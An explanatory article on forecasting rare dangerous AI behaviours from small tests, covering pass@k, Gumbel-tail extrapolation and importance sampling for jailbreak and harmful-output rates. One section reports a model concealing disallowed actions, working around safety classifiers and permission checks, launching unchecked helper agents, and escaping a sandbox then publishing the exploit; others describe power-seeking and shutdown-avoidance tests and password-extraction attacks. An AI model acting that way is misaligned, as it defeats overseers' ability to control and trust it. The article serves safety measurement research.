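# Detecting early signs of emergent dangerous capabilities from outlier model behaviours

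## What counts as an early sign in a model's rare outputs?

Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, which are skills that could do serious harm if someone misused them or the model used them without being asked. Examples include breaking into computer systems and explaining how to make a weapon. A test may detect such a skill only after the model has mastered it, so researchers look for earlier signs. One possible sign is a rare output, something a model does once in thousands of attempts when it normally fails, refuses or does something else. Whether rare outputs predict later capabilities depends partly on statistics and partly on how models change as developers train them.

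The idea of testing as an early warning took its present form in May 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) urged developers to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them harmfully. It listed nine such capabilities, including hacking, deception and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out of its environment and keep itself running elsewhere. It also advised developers to study weaker models for warning signs before a large training run and try to forecast what the bigger model will do. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) gave the proposal its popular name.

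The proposal's stated limits are that some capabilities appear only at larger scale, nobody can think of every route to harm, and models can have unnoticed abilities. For example, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step.

Developers have since built the idea into their safety rules. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes "early warning evaluations" and sets "alert thresholds" low enough that a model should cross them before it reaches a critical level of capability. These measures depend mainly on tests for known risks. Rare outputs might provide further warning when a model still scores close to zero on such a test, or when no test exists.

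### Why a model has rare outputs at all

A language model usually generates text by drawing each next piece at random from a weighted set of options, so the same question can get different answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. If the query asks how to make chlorine gas and the behaviour is giving working instructions, each answer either contains them or doesn't, but the elicitation probability can be any number from 0 to 1. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, below 0.01, including queries that the model refuses most of the time.

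A behaviour that appears in one conversation in 1,000 can be rare in two different ways. Every query may have a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing it, or one query in 1,000 may produce it every time while the others never do. A tester who only counts incidents may see the same total in both cases. In the second case, however, anyone who finds the right query can produce the behaviour at will, and a tester who resamples the other 999 queries will never see it. The word "tail", meaning the rare and extreme end of a distribution, can refer to either the unusual answers to one query or the unusual queries.

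### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do when it tries under good conditions, such as writing a program that sorts a list correctly. A propensity is how often it does something without being told to, such as adding flattery to its answers. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. Its assignments are worse than it could make them, and more skill at scheduling would not fix that.

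A count of rare dangerous outputs is not enough to tell whether a model usually lacks the ability to produce them or usually withholds them. Suppose a model gives correct instructions for a poison once in 10,000 requests. It may know the recipe perfectly and almost always refuse to share it, or it may comply every time and almost always get the chemistry wrong. In the first case, the model might become dangerous as soon as somebody finds a way around its refusals, while in the second it would have to get better at chemistry first.

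An emergent capability is one that stronger models have and weaker ones lack, and that a simple trend in test scores did not predict. If three successive models scored zero at multiplying large numbers and the fourth got most of them right, multiplication would be an emergent capability of the fourth. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is stricter, requiring that the capability be hard to predict even with full information about the training. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real or the ability was growing gradually at levels the tests could not detect.

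Pass@k, a common measure, can detect an ability even when a model scores zero on single attempts. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made it a standard measure by using it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. The paper shows three example problems, on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A tester who tried the hardest of these once would almost certainly have judged it beyond the model. If the true success rate is 0.005, 100 attempts would solve it 39% of the time.

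Nobody knows the true rate in practice, so Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k from a larger batch. They draw n samples, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one correct program in 200, this gives a pass@100 of 50%, since a random half of the batch contains the correct program half the time. Putting the observed rate of 1 in 200 into the simpler formula gives 39%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The estimator also needs the samples to be independent draws from the model's outputs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out this condition because people have applied the formula where it fails.

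### Three kinds of outlier

An outlier, here, is an output far from what the model usually produces, in success, in severity or in kind.

**A rare success at a hard task**, as in the Codex case, is evidence of capability only where luck is an unlikely explanation. A guess at a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, whereas a program that passes all its tests (Chen and colleagues used an average of 7.7 per problem) rarely does so by accident. It also matters whether anyone can recognise the success. A version of Codex with extra training produced at least one correct program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems, but when Chen and colleagues picked the program the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, the figure dropped to 44.5%. An attacker trying to break into a server learns immediately which attempt worked, but someone with 100 recipes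 for a toxin, 99 of them wrong, would find it much harder to identify the right one.

A rare harmful act is mainly evidence about a model's propensities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, published in April 2026, reported that earlier versions of the model had taken actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to hide them, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. In one case, the model got the exact answer to an estimation question through a method its instructions prohibited and did not flag it. Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rarely had launched helper agents with those checks switched off. Anthropic put these cases at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal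 of its own. The two percentages are not comparable because they count different acts over different units, and they include only the cases Anthropic noticed.

**A kind of behaviour nobody had listed** is harder to treat statistically, because it has no measured rate to extrapolate from until someone names it and starts counting it. During a test, Mythos Preview worked out a multi-step exploit that took it from a restricted system to the open internet, and told the researcher as requested. It then posted details of the exploit, unasked, on several obscure but public websites. Someone writing a test for escape would check whether the model got out, but would have little reason to check whether it published the method afterwards.

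One episode can fall under more than one of these headings. Here, the exploit was a success at a hard task and the posting was the surprise. Not every surprise is dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reserves "dangerous capability" for a skill that materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. By that standard, switching into flawless Latin verse once in a million answers is an outlier but not a dangerous capability.

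### What a small test misses

Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of the same work, describes a jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards) that fails in thousands of test attempts but works within the first million real ones.

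If a behaviour has probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. A test of 200 attempts therefore has an 82% chance (0.999^200) of missing a behaviour with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt, even though that behaviour would occur about 1,000 times in a million uses.

| True rate | Chance that 200 attempts show nothing | Chance that 1,000 attempts show nothing | Expected number in a million uses |
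|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | under 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99% | 10 |

When some queries are more likely than others to elicit a behaviour, Jones and colleagues multiply together each query's probability of not eliciting it. The probability that at least one of n queries elicits the behaviour is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i does. A few risky queries can account for most of this probability.

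If n attempts produce no event, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, which gives p ≈ 2.996/n once n is larger than about 30. So 200 attempts without an event rule out rates above 1.5% at that confidence level, but the event could still occur as many as 15,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 attempts without an event, and lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000.

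Seeing the behaviour once also leaves its rate uncertain. One event in 1,000 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The event does show that the rate is above zero, a possibility that no number of attempts without the behaviour could have ruled out.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand samples from one prompt bound the rate only for that prompt. Real users also send prompts that testers did not think of, and some search for prompts that produce the behaviour.

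### Three different predictions

People who call a rare output an early sign may have any of three forecasts in mind.

- **The same model, used more.** The model stays as it is and only the number of draws grows. Provided that real queries look like the test queries, probability theory does most of the work, and Jones and colleagues have built a method for forecasting from a small test to much larger numbers of queries.
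- **The same model, trained further.** Training alters the probabilities themselves. It may reward a rare success until it becomes routine, or penalise a rare harmful act until it disappears, and the earlier rate does not reveal which will happen.
- **A stronger successor.** This is a different model, often with different training data and methods as well as greater size. Any forecast has to rest on how earlier generations compared with one another.

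The Codex results include comparisons by number of attempts, training and model size. A Codex model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. With one attempt at each problem, a GPT model of the same size solved none, but it solved 28.8% after further training on public code and 37.7% after more training on selected functions. A Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% at the first attempt, compared with 28.8% for the larger one.

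These totals cover the whole set of problems, so they do not show whether the large model reliably solved the same problems that the small model solved once in 200 tries. A rare success is a useful sign of what a successor will do only if successors tend to reliably solve the tasks that earlier models rarely solved.

Evidence for one of these forecasts is therefore not evidence for another. Suppose a model hides that it broke a rule in 1 of every 100,000 interactions. If its developer releases it unchanged, the developer can expect about ten cases per million interactions. But that rate is no reason to expect the next model to do it more often, since training may have removed the behaviour or made the new model better at escaping notice.

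The time available to respond also differs. Lead time, the interval between the first detectable sign of a capability and its reliable appearance, applies to further training and to successor models, where a developer might have weeks or months. It does not apply to increased use, which produces more instances of a behaviour without making it reliable. At a million interactions a day, those ten cases occur on the first day.

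## Can a small test forecast what a model will do across millions of uses?

By the rule of three, a dangerous behaviour that never appears in 1,000 test queries could still occur up to about 3,000 times in a million uses. But the test can provide more information than this, because some queries come closer to producing the behaviour than others. Jones and colleagues measure how close each query came, estimate how quickly queries become rarer as they get closer, and extrapolate that pattern to many more queries. The idea comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples.

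### The statistics of record values

Engineers who design a flood wall to withstand the worst flood in 1,000 years usually have to extrapolate from much shorter records, such as the highest water level from each of the last 80 years.

The central theorem of extreme value theory does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. It concerns the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. This maximum tends to increase with n, so statisticians rescale it by subtracting one constant and dividing by another, both chosen to suit n. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum settles into a stable shape as n grows, that shape must belong to one of three families, whatever the original distribution.

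| Family | Limiting distribution | Example of a source | Largest value with ten times as many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) | Exponential distribution | Rises by a fixed amount |
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−α)), for x > 0 | Pareto distribution, often used for wealth | Grows by a fixed factor |
| Weibull | exp(−(−x)^α), for x < 0 | Any number from 0 to 1, equally likely | Closes nine-tenths of the gap to the ceiling |

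The choice of family matters more the further one extrapolates. Suppose a river reaches 4 metres once in 10 years and 5 metres once in 100. If each tenfold increase in rarity adds a metre, as in a Gumbel tail, the once-in-1,000-years flood is 6 metres. If it multiplies the height by 1.25, as in a Fréchet tail, that flood is only slightly higher, at 6.25 metres. For a once-in-a-million-years flood, the Gumbel tail gives 9 metres and the Fréchet tail gives 12.2 metres.

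The theorem assumes independent draws from a distribution that stays the same. Paving over the land upstream would change the distribution, so new floods would no longer resemble old ones. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a stable shape exists, or give the number of draws it takes to get close to one.

### From test scores to a forecast

For a language model, the draws are queries and the height of the flood is the elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer to a query shows the behaviour. Jones and colleagues first convert each p to a score:

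ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.001 becomes a score of −1.93, 0.01 becomes −1.53, 0.5 becomes 0.37 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. The riskiest query still has the highest score, but scores, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

The next step is to rank the test queries by score and estimate how rare each high score is. Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) is the most detailed independent study of the method. It infers from one of the method's published graphs that the i-th highest of m scores counts as a 1-in-(m + 1)/i event. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score therefore represents about 1 query in 1,000, and the tenth about 1 in 100. The fraction of queries that score above ψ is the survival function, S(ψ).

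In a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the survival function is 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)). Far out in the tail the inner exponential is tiny, and for any tiny ε, 1 − e^(−ε) is almost exactly ε. So S(ψ) is close to e^(−(ψ−μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a = −1/β and b = μ/β

Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method. They fit the line to only the ten highest scores, using ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

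A forecast for n queries needs the score that one query in n exceeds. Call it Q(n). By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print log n − b instead, which does not follow from the previous line of their derivation. Schwarzer and Niekum print log n + b. The difference matters to anyone who copies the formula, as the example below shows.

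Finally, p = exp(−e^(−Q(n))) turns the score back into a probability. Combining the steps gives −log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a), a power law in which −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 0.001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.01. These two points determine a line with a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.58. Between them, −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, and along the line it falls by a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

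| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest query | −log p | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 4.61 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 3.07 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 2.05 | 0.13 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 1.36 | 0.26 (forecast) |

With the sign of b reversed, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 0.99 instead of 0.046.

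Jones and colleagues compare the procedure to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down.

### Three measures of risk

The last column of the table gives the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. It matters most when a single very effective prompt could cause harm, for instance because its author can reuse or share it.

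A developer may instead want to know how many queries produce the behaviour routinely. Behaviour frequency measures this as the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, the line gives a frequency of about 1 in 51,000 for a threshold of 0.1 and about 1 in 47 million for a threshold of 0.5. A deployment of a million queries would contain about 20 that produce the behaviour more than a tenth of the time, and probably none that produce it more than half the time.

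Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour. It can be high even if no single query is very risky. If the line in the example held for all queries, not only the riskiest, the average elicitation probability would be about 0.00007, which would produce about 70 instances in a million uses.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues began with 19 requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw the information out. The researchers split each set of queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment. They then used only the test set to forecast the worst query in the deployment. They made these forecasts for Claude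 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

For most of these experiments, p was the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which researchers can calculate in a single pass through the model without sampling answers. That made it practical to check forecasts against 90,000 real values. However, this probability understates the danger, because a model can word the same information in many other ways.

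The comparison method, a log-normal baseline, fits a normal curve to all the test scores and estimates the extremes from that curve. The table reports most errors on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| What the forecast was for | Measure of accuracy | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst-query risk | Average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
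| Harmful information: worst-query risk | Share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Harmful information: behaviour frequency | Average log error | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Harmful information: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | Average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | Average absolute error | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | Average log error | 1.05 | 4.10 |

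The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Their average log error was 1.7, equivalent to a factor of 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were very small, and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. Larger tests reduced the error. In forecasts for 10,000 queries, the average log error fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000. Of the forecasts from 900 test queries to 90,000 queries, 86% came within a factor of ten.

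Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The log-normal baseline made them more than twice as often as the method it was compared with. Its shape is fitted to ordinary queries, and a small error in estimating the extremes becomes a huge error in the predicted number of queries that cross a threshold.

The result closest to real use came from a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted how many contained a key piece of the harmful information, whatever the wording. The average log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the deployment's worst query would be as bad as the test's worst gave an error of 0.47. When no test query elicited the information in more than half of its answers but some deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of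 the time. But the deployments had only 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model chooses to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives an assistant for a job such as sales or medical advice. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions under each prompt and recorded the probability of the misaligned option. The forecasts were good overall, with an average error of 0.05, but this includes easy cases in which the test had already found a prompt that led the model to pick the misaligned option. Where the test had found none, the error rose to 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions, the forecasts and the baseline did about equally well. A model may also behave differently when it has real tools and isn't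 choosing between two written options.

Besides deciding whether to release a model, developers could use the forecasts to monitor it during deployment, by tracking the highest elicitation probability so far and refitting the line as queries come in. The method can also help testers choose between a cheap model that writes many attack queries and an expensive one that writes fewer. It picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

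### How much rests on ten points and a straight line

The theorem does not by itself justify the straight line. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls as a power of the effort put in. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of search, so they suggest it may follow a similar law. This analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that the line is right. The maximum of many draws from a normal distribution also tends to the Gumbel shape, even though the normal's log survival function curves. The theorem is therefore as compatible with the log-normal baseline as with the straight-line method that beat it. The experiments favour a straight line for these queries over these distances.

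A forecast from ten points also depends heavily on chance, because the top score is a single draw. In the worked example, halving the top query's probability to 0.005 would cut the forecast for a million queries from 0.26 to 0.09, and doubling it to 0.02 would raise the forecast to 0.49. A ten-point fit is still steadier than a two-point one.

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically where the errors come from. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, chance variation in the ten scores makes the forecast too high on average. When the deployment is ten times the size of the test, the excess is about what the line would add if the number of queries doubled. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated only 34% of the time. If the tail bends, the forecast can be too high where extreme scores grow more slowly than the line, or too low where they grow faster.

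Their measurements on real prompts show that it is hard to know in advance whether a forecast will be too high or too low. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, and defined the risk as the probability that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, would open its reply with an offensive word. Each forecast was for ten times as many prompts as the test contained. On average, the forecasts were too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and well above the true value with 25,000. So a bigger test didn't steadily improve the forecast, although it had for Jones and colleagues.

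Schwarzer and Niekum then tried eleven models of very different sizes on prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These figures are pessimistic because they cover only the worst deployment sizes and because each test had only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest test Jones and colleagues used. Still, the prompts came from real users, and underestimating risk is the more dangerous kind of error.

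How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. The original experiments extrapolate by a factor of at most about 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. Jones and colleagues argue that going further takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The extra distance is short on the plot, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is six tenfold steps, twice as many as anyone in these studies has checked. The effect of a small error in the slope grows with each step.

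### Queries the test never contained

A straight line fitted to the test scores can only describe the kinds of query in the test. If a rare kind of query almost always produces the behaviour while the others almost never do, a small test will probably include none of that kind, and you could not infer that it exists from the other scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately set up a test that would usually miss a rare kind of attack. They gave a model a secret password, told it never to reveal it, and sent prompts that tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts contained strings that a computer had optimised to break the model. A test of 44 prompts usually had none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one, so the forecast tended to be too low. When the researchers drew the test only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment from the others, the forecast's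 squared error more than quadrupled.

Checking that test queries look like real ones is a weaker safeguard than it seems. If 2 queries in every million were replaced with far more dangerous ones, the original and altered sets would be practically identical by the usual measures of overall difference, yet a million draws from the altered set would have an 86% chance of including at least one of the dangerous queries. Schwarzer and Niekum proved more generally that two sets of queries can be arbitrarily similar overall and still differ by any amount at the dangerous extreme.

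Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they leave out people who adapt their prompts to the model's replies. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) do something similar at OpenAI, using an unreleased model to replay real conversations. They expected to detect new behaviours only down to a rate of about 30 per million. Extrapolating from the same conversations could in principle estimate the rates of rarer behaviours. Neither approach covers users who start doing something new because the new model makes it possible.

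A test that includes only one wording of each harmful request can miss most of the risk attached to that request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. The rewrites often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to a model called Phi-4, the probability went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

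Angell and colleagues also made the forecasts more realistic by using the estimated probability of any harmful answer instead of a fixed target sentence, which a more efficient sampling technique made practical. They estimated these probabilities for 30% of the rewrites and used them to predict the chance that the highest probability among the remaining queries would exceed a given level. The predictions were close, but the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and because the split was random, the test set would have included reworded versions of most unseen queries. The result supports using better probability estimates more than it supports long-range extrapolation.

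Any forecasting method can fail if the small test omits a kind of query, so one response is to change the model. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models so that the line fitted to a small test would predict the worst cases in a larger set. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On real toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of about three, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. An earlier attempt on similar prompts had damaged the models so badly that they answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the approach would work on a leading commercial system. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer,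 for instance by leaking the password later in its reply.

### When users try the same thing again

Some users adapt by resending a request until it works. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how often this will succeed. Each harmful request has its own chance of success per attempt, and they assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still fail after N attempts then shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests are very hard to get through. For example, if 40% of requests still fail after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will still fail after 1,000.

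Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change as attempts are repeated. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. A developer who ranks attacks by single attempts could therefore underestimate the one that succeeds more often when repeated.

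This forecast covers more attempts at known requests, while the Gumbel-tail method covers more requests. Real deployments involve both. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted numbers are specific to the set of requests used and could change with a different set. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) make a related criticism of Jones and colleagues, that the power law may reflect how the harmfulness of prompts varies within a dataset more than how the model's own outputs vary. The forecasts can still be right for that dataset, but the slope describes the model and the queries together, so two models' slopes are comparable only if the queries were the same.

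### What "emergence" means in these forecasts

Jones and colleagues describe their results as predicting the emergence of undesirable behaviours. They use "emergence" to mean that a behaviour shows up once a fixed model has received enough queries. The model does not change between the test and deployment, so it could have produced the behaviour on the first day if it had received the right query. When the term is applied to stronger models, an emergent capability is one that weaker models lack. The formula for Q(n) includes the number of queries but not further training or a larger model.

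The forecasts about dangerous substances also mostly concern refusals. The assistants in these experiments had learned to refuse requests about them, and Jones and colleagues treat the chance of a correct answer as the chance of getting past that training. A rising line therefore means that users will find more gaps in a model's refusals as they send more queries, not that the model is learning chemistry.

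The method's accuracy also varies from one model to the next. Among the Gemma 3 models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested on toxic prompts, the worst underestimate was by a factor of 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next size up and 246 for the largest. Jones and colleagues forecast each model's behaviour only from tests of that same model.

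## How can outputs too rare to sample be measured?

The Gumbel-tail method needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and many of these are too small to measure by counting. If a behaviour has probability p, a tester who samples N answers expects to see it Np times, give or take about √(Np), so the relative error is about 1/√(Np). Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% requires about 100 occurrences, which takes about ten million samples.

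### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that produces the behaviour more often, then counts each occurrence for less. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The tester draws k answers from the altered model and computes:

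estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Each sample is an answer x, drawn with probability Q(x), that adds h(x)P(x)/Q(x) to the sum. P(x) is the answer's probability under the original model, and h(x) is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Q(x) cancels in the expected value, so the estimate equals, on average, the total of P(x) over all answers that show the behaviour, which is the original model's true rate.

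Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and the altered model gives it 1 time in 5. Each occurrence from the altered model then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 answers from the altered model, the harmful answer should appear about 100 times, so the estimate of the original model's rate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. The standard error is about 9% of that rate. Plain sampling from the original model would need more than a million answers to be as precise.

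A poorly chosen altered model can give a badly misleading estimate. Suppose the original model gives each of two harmful answers 1 time in 20,000, and the altered model gives one of them 1 time in 5 but the other only once in a million. A test of 500 answers will almost certainly contain only the common one, so the estimate will be half the true rate. It will also look precise, because it rests on about 100 occurrences. In about 1 test in 2,000, the other answer turns up with a weight of 50 and pushes the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. The estimates would average out to the true rate over enough repetitions, but any single test gives a wrong number. If the altered model could never give the second answer, even the average would be too low.

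The same arithmetic applies when the query is rare rather than the answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for this case using three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and English words in random order. The models always output the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word), and the rare event was that this was one particular token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, then chose up to 256 tokens per model and input type with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method had to estimate these rates from only about 65,000 runs.

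Wu and Hilton tried two ways of altering the inputs. One treats each position in the input separately and favours tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The position-by-position method did better on the smallest model and the random walk on the largest, probably because larger models respond more to combinations. Both methods amount to red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. They note that any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if the tester can compute the ratio P/Q.

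Angell and colleagues estimated how often five openly available chat models give harmful full answers to a fixed query. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. With randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully, but over 10,000 samples per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

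Angell and colleagues then made an altered copy of each model that gave harmful answers more often. A copy that departs further from the original produces more harmful answers, but the weights on its answers become more uneven, so they used an automatic search to balance the two. For every model, the copy chosen this way gave the lowest error among those they compared. Estimates from 1,000 of the altered copy's answers mostly agreed with the rates among 10,000 answers from the original model. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from the original would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

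The agreement is good evidence for rates well above 1 in 10,000 and weaker evidence below that. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, only one harmful answer is expected among the 10,000 ordinary answers, so the sampled rate is very noisy, and the comparison leaves out requests for which sampling found none. The estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4 is therefore far too low to check this way. Errors by the automated judge that labels answers as harmful also matter more as rates fall. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would roughly double an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000.

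### Extrapolating from a model's internal values

Importance sampling has to find at least one example of the event, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which estimates the rate from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs.

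The simplest version records how far the target token's score falls below the top score on each input. It fits an adjusted normal curve to these gaps and uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would be zero.

A more elaborate version splits each input's list of activations into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and the other containing everything else. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion synthetic cases, and the estimate is the share of these in which the target token scores highest. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100 million takes only about 10,000 real samples if the two parts contribute equally to the event, but recombining doesn't reduce the number needed if only one part matters.

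Wu and Hilton compared the methods using the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, standing in for plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
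| Extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the best result on the four-layer model, 1.48, is no better than always guessing 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high.

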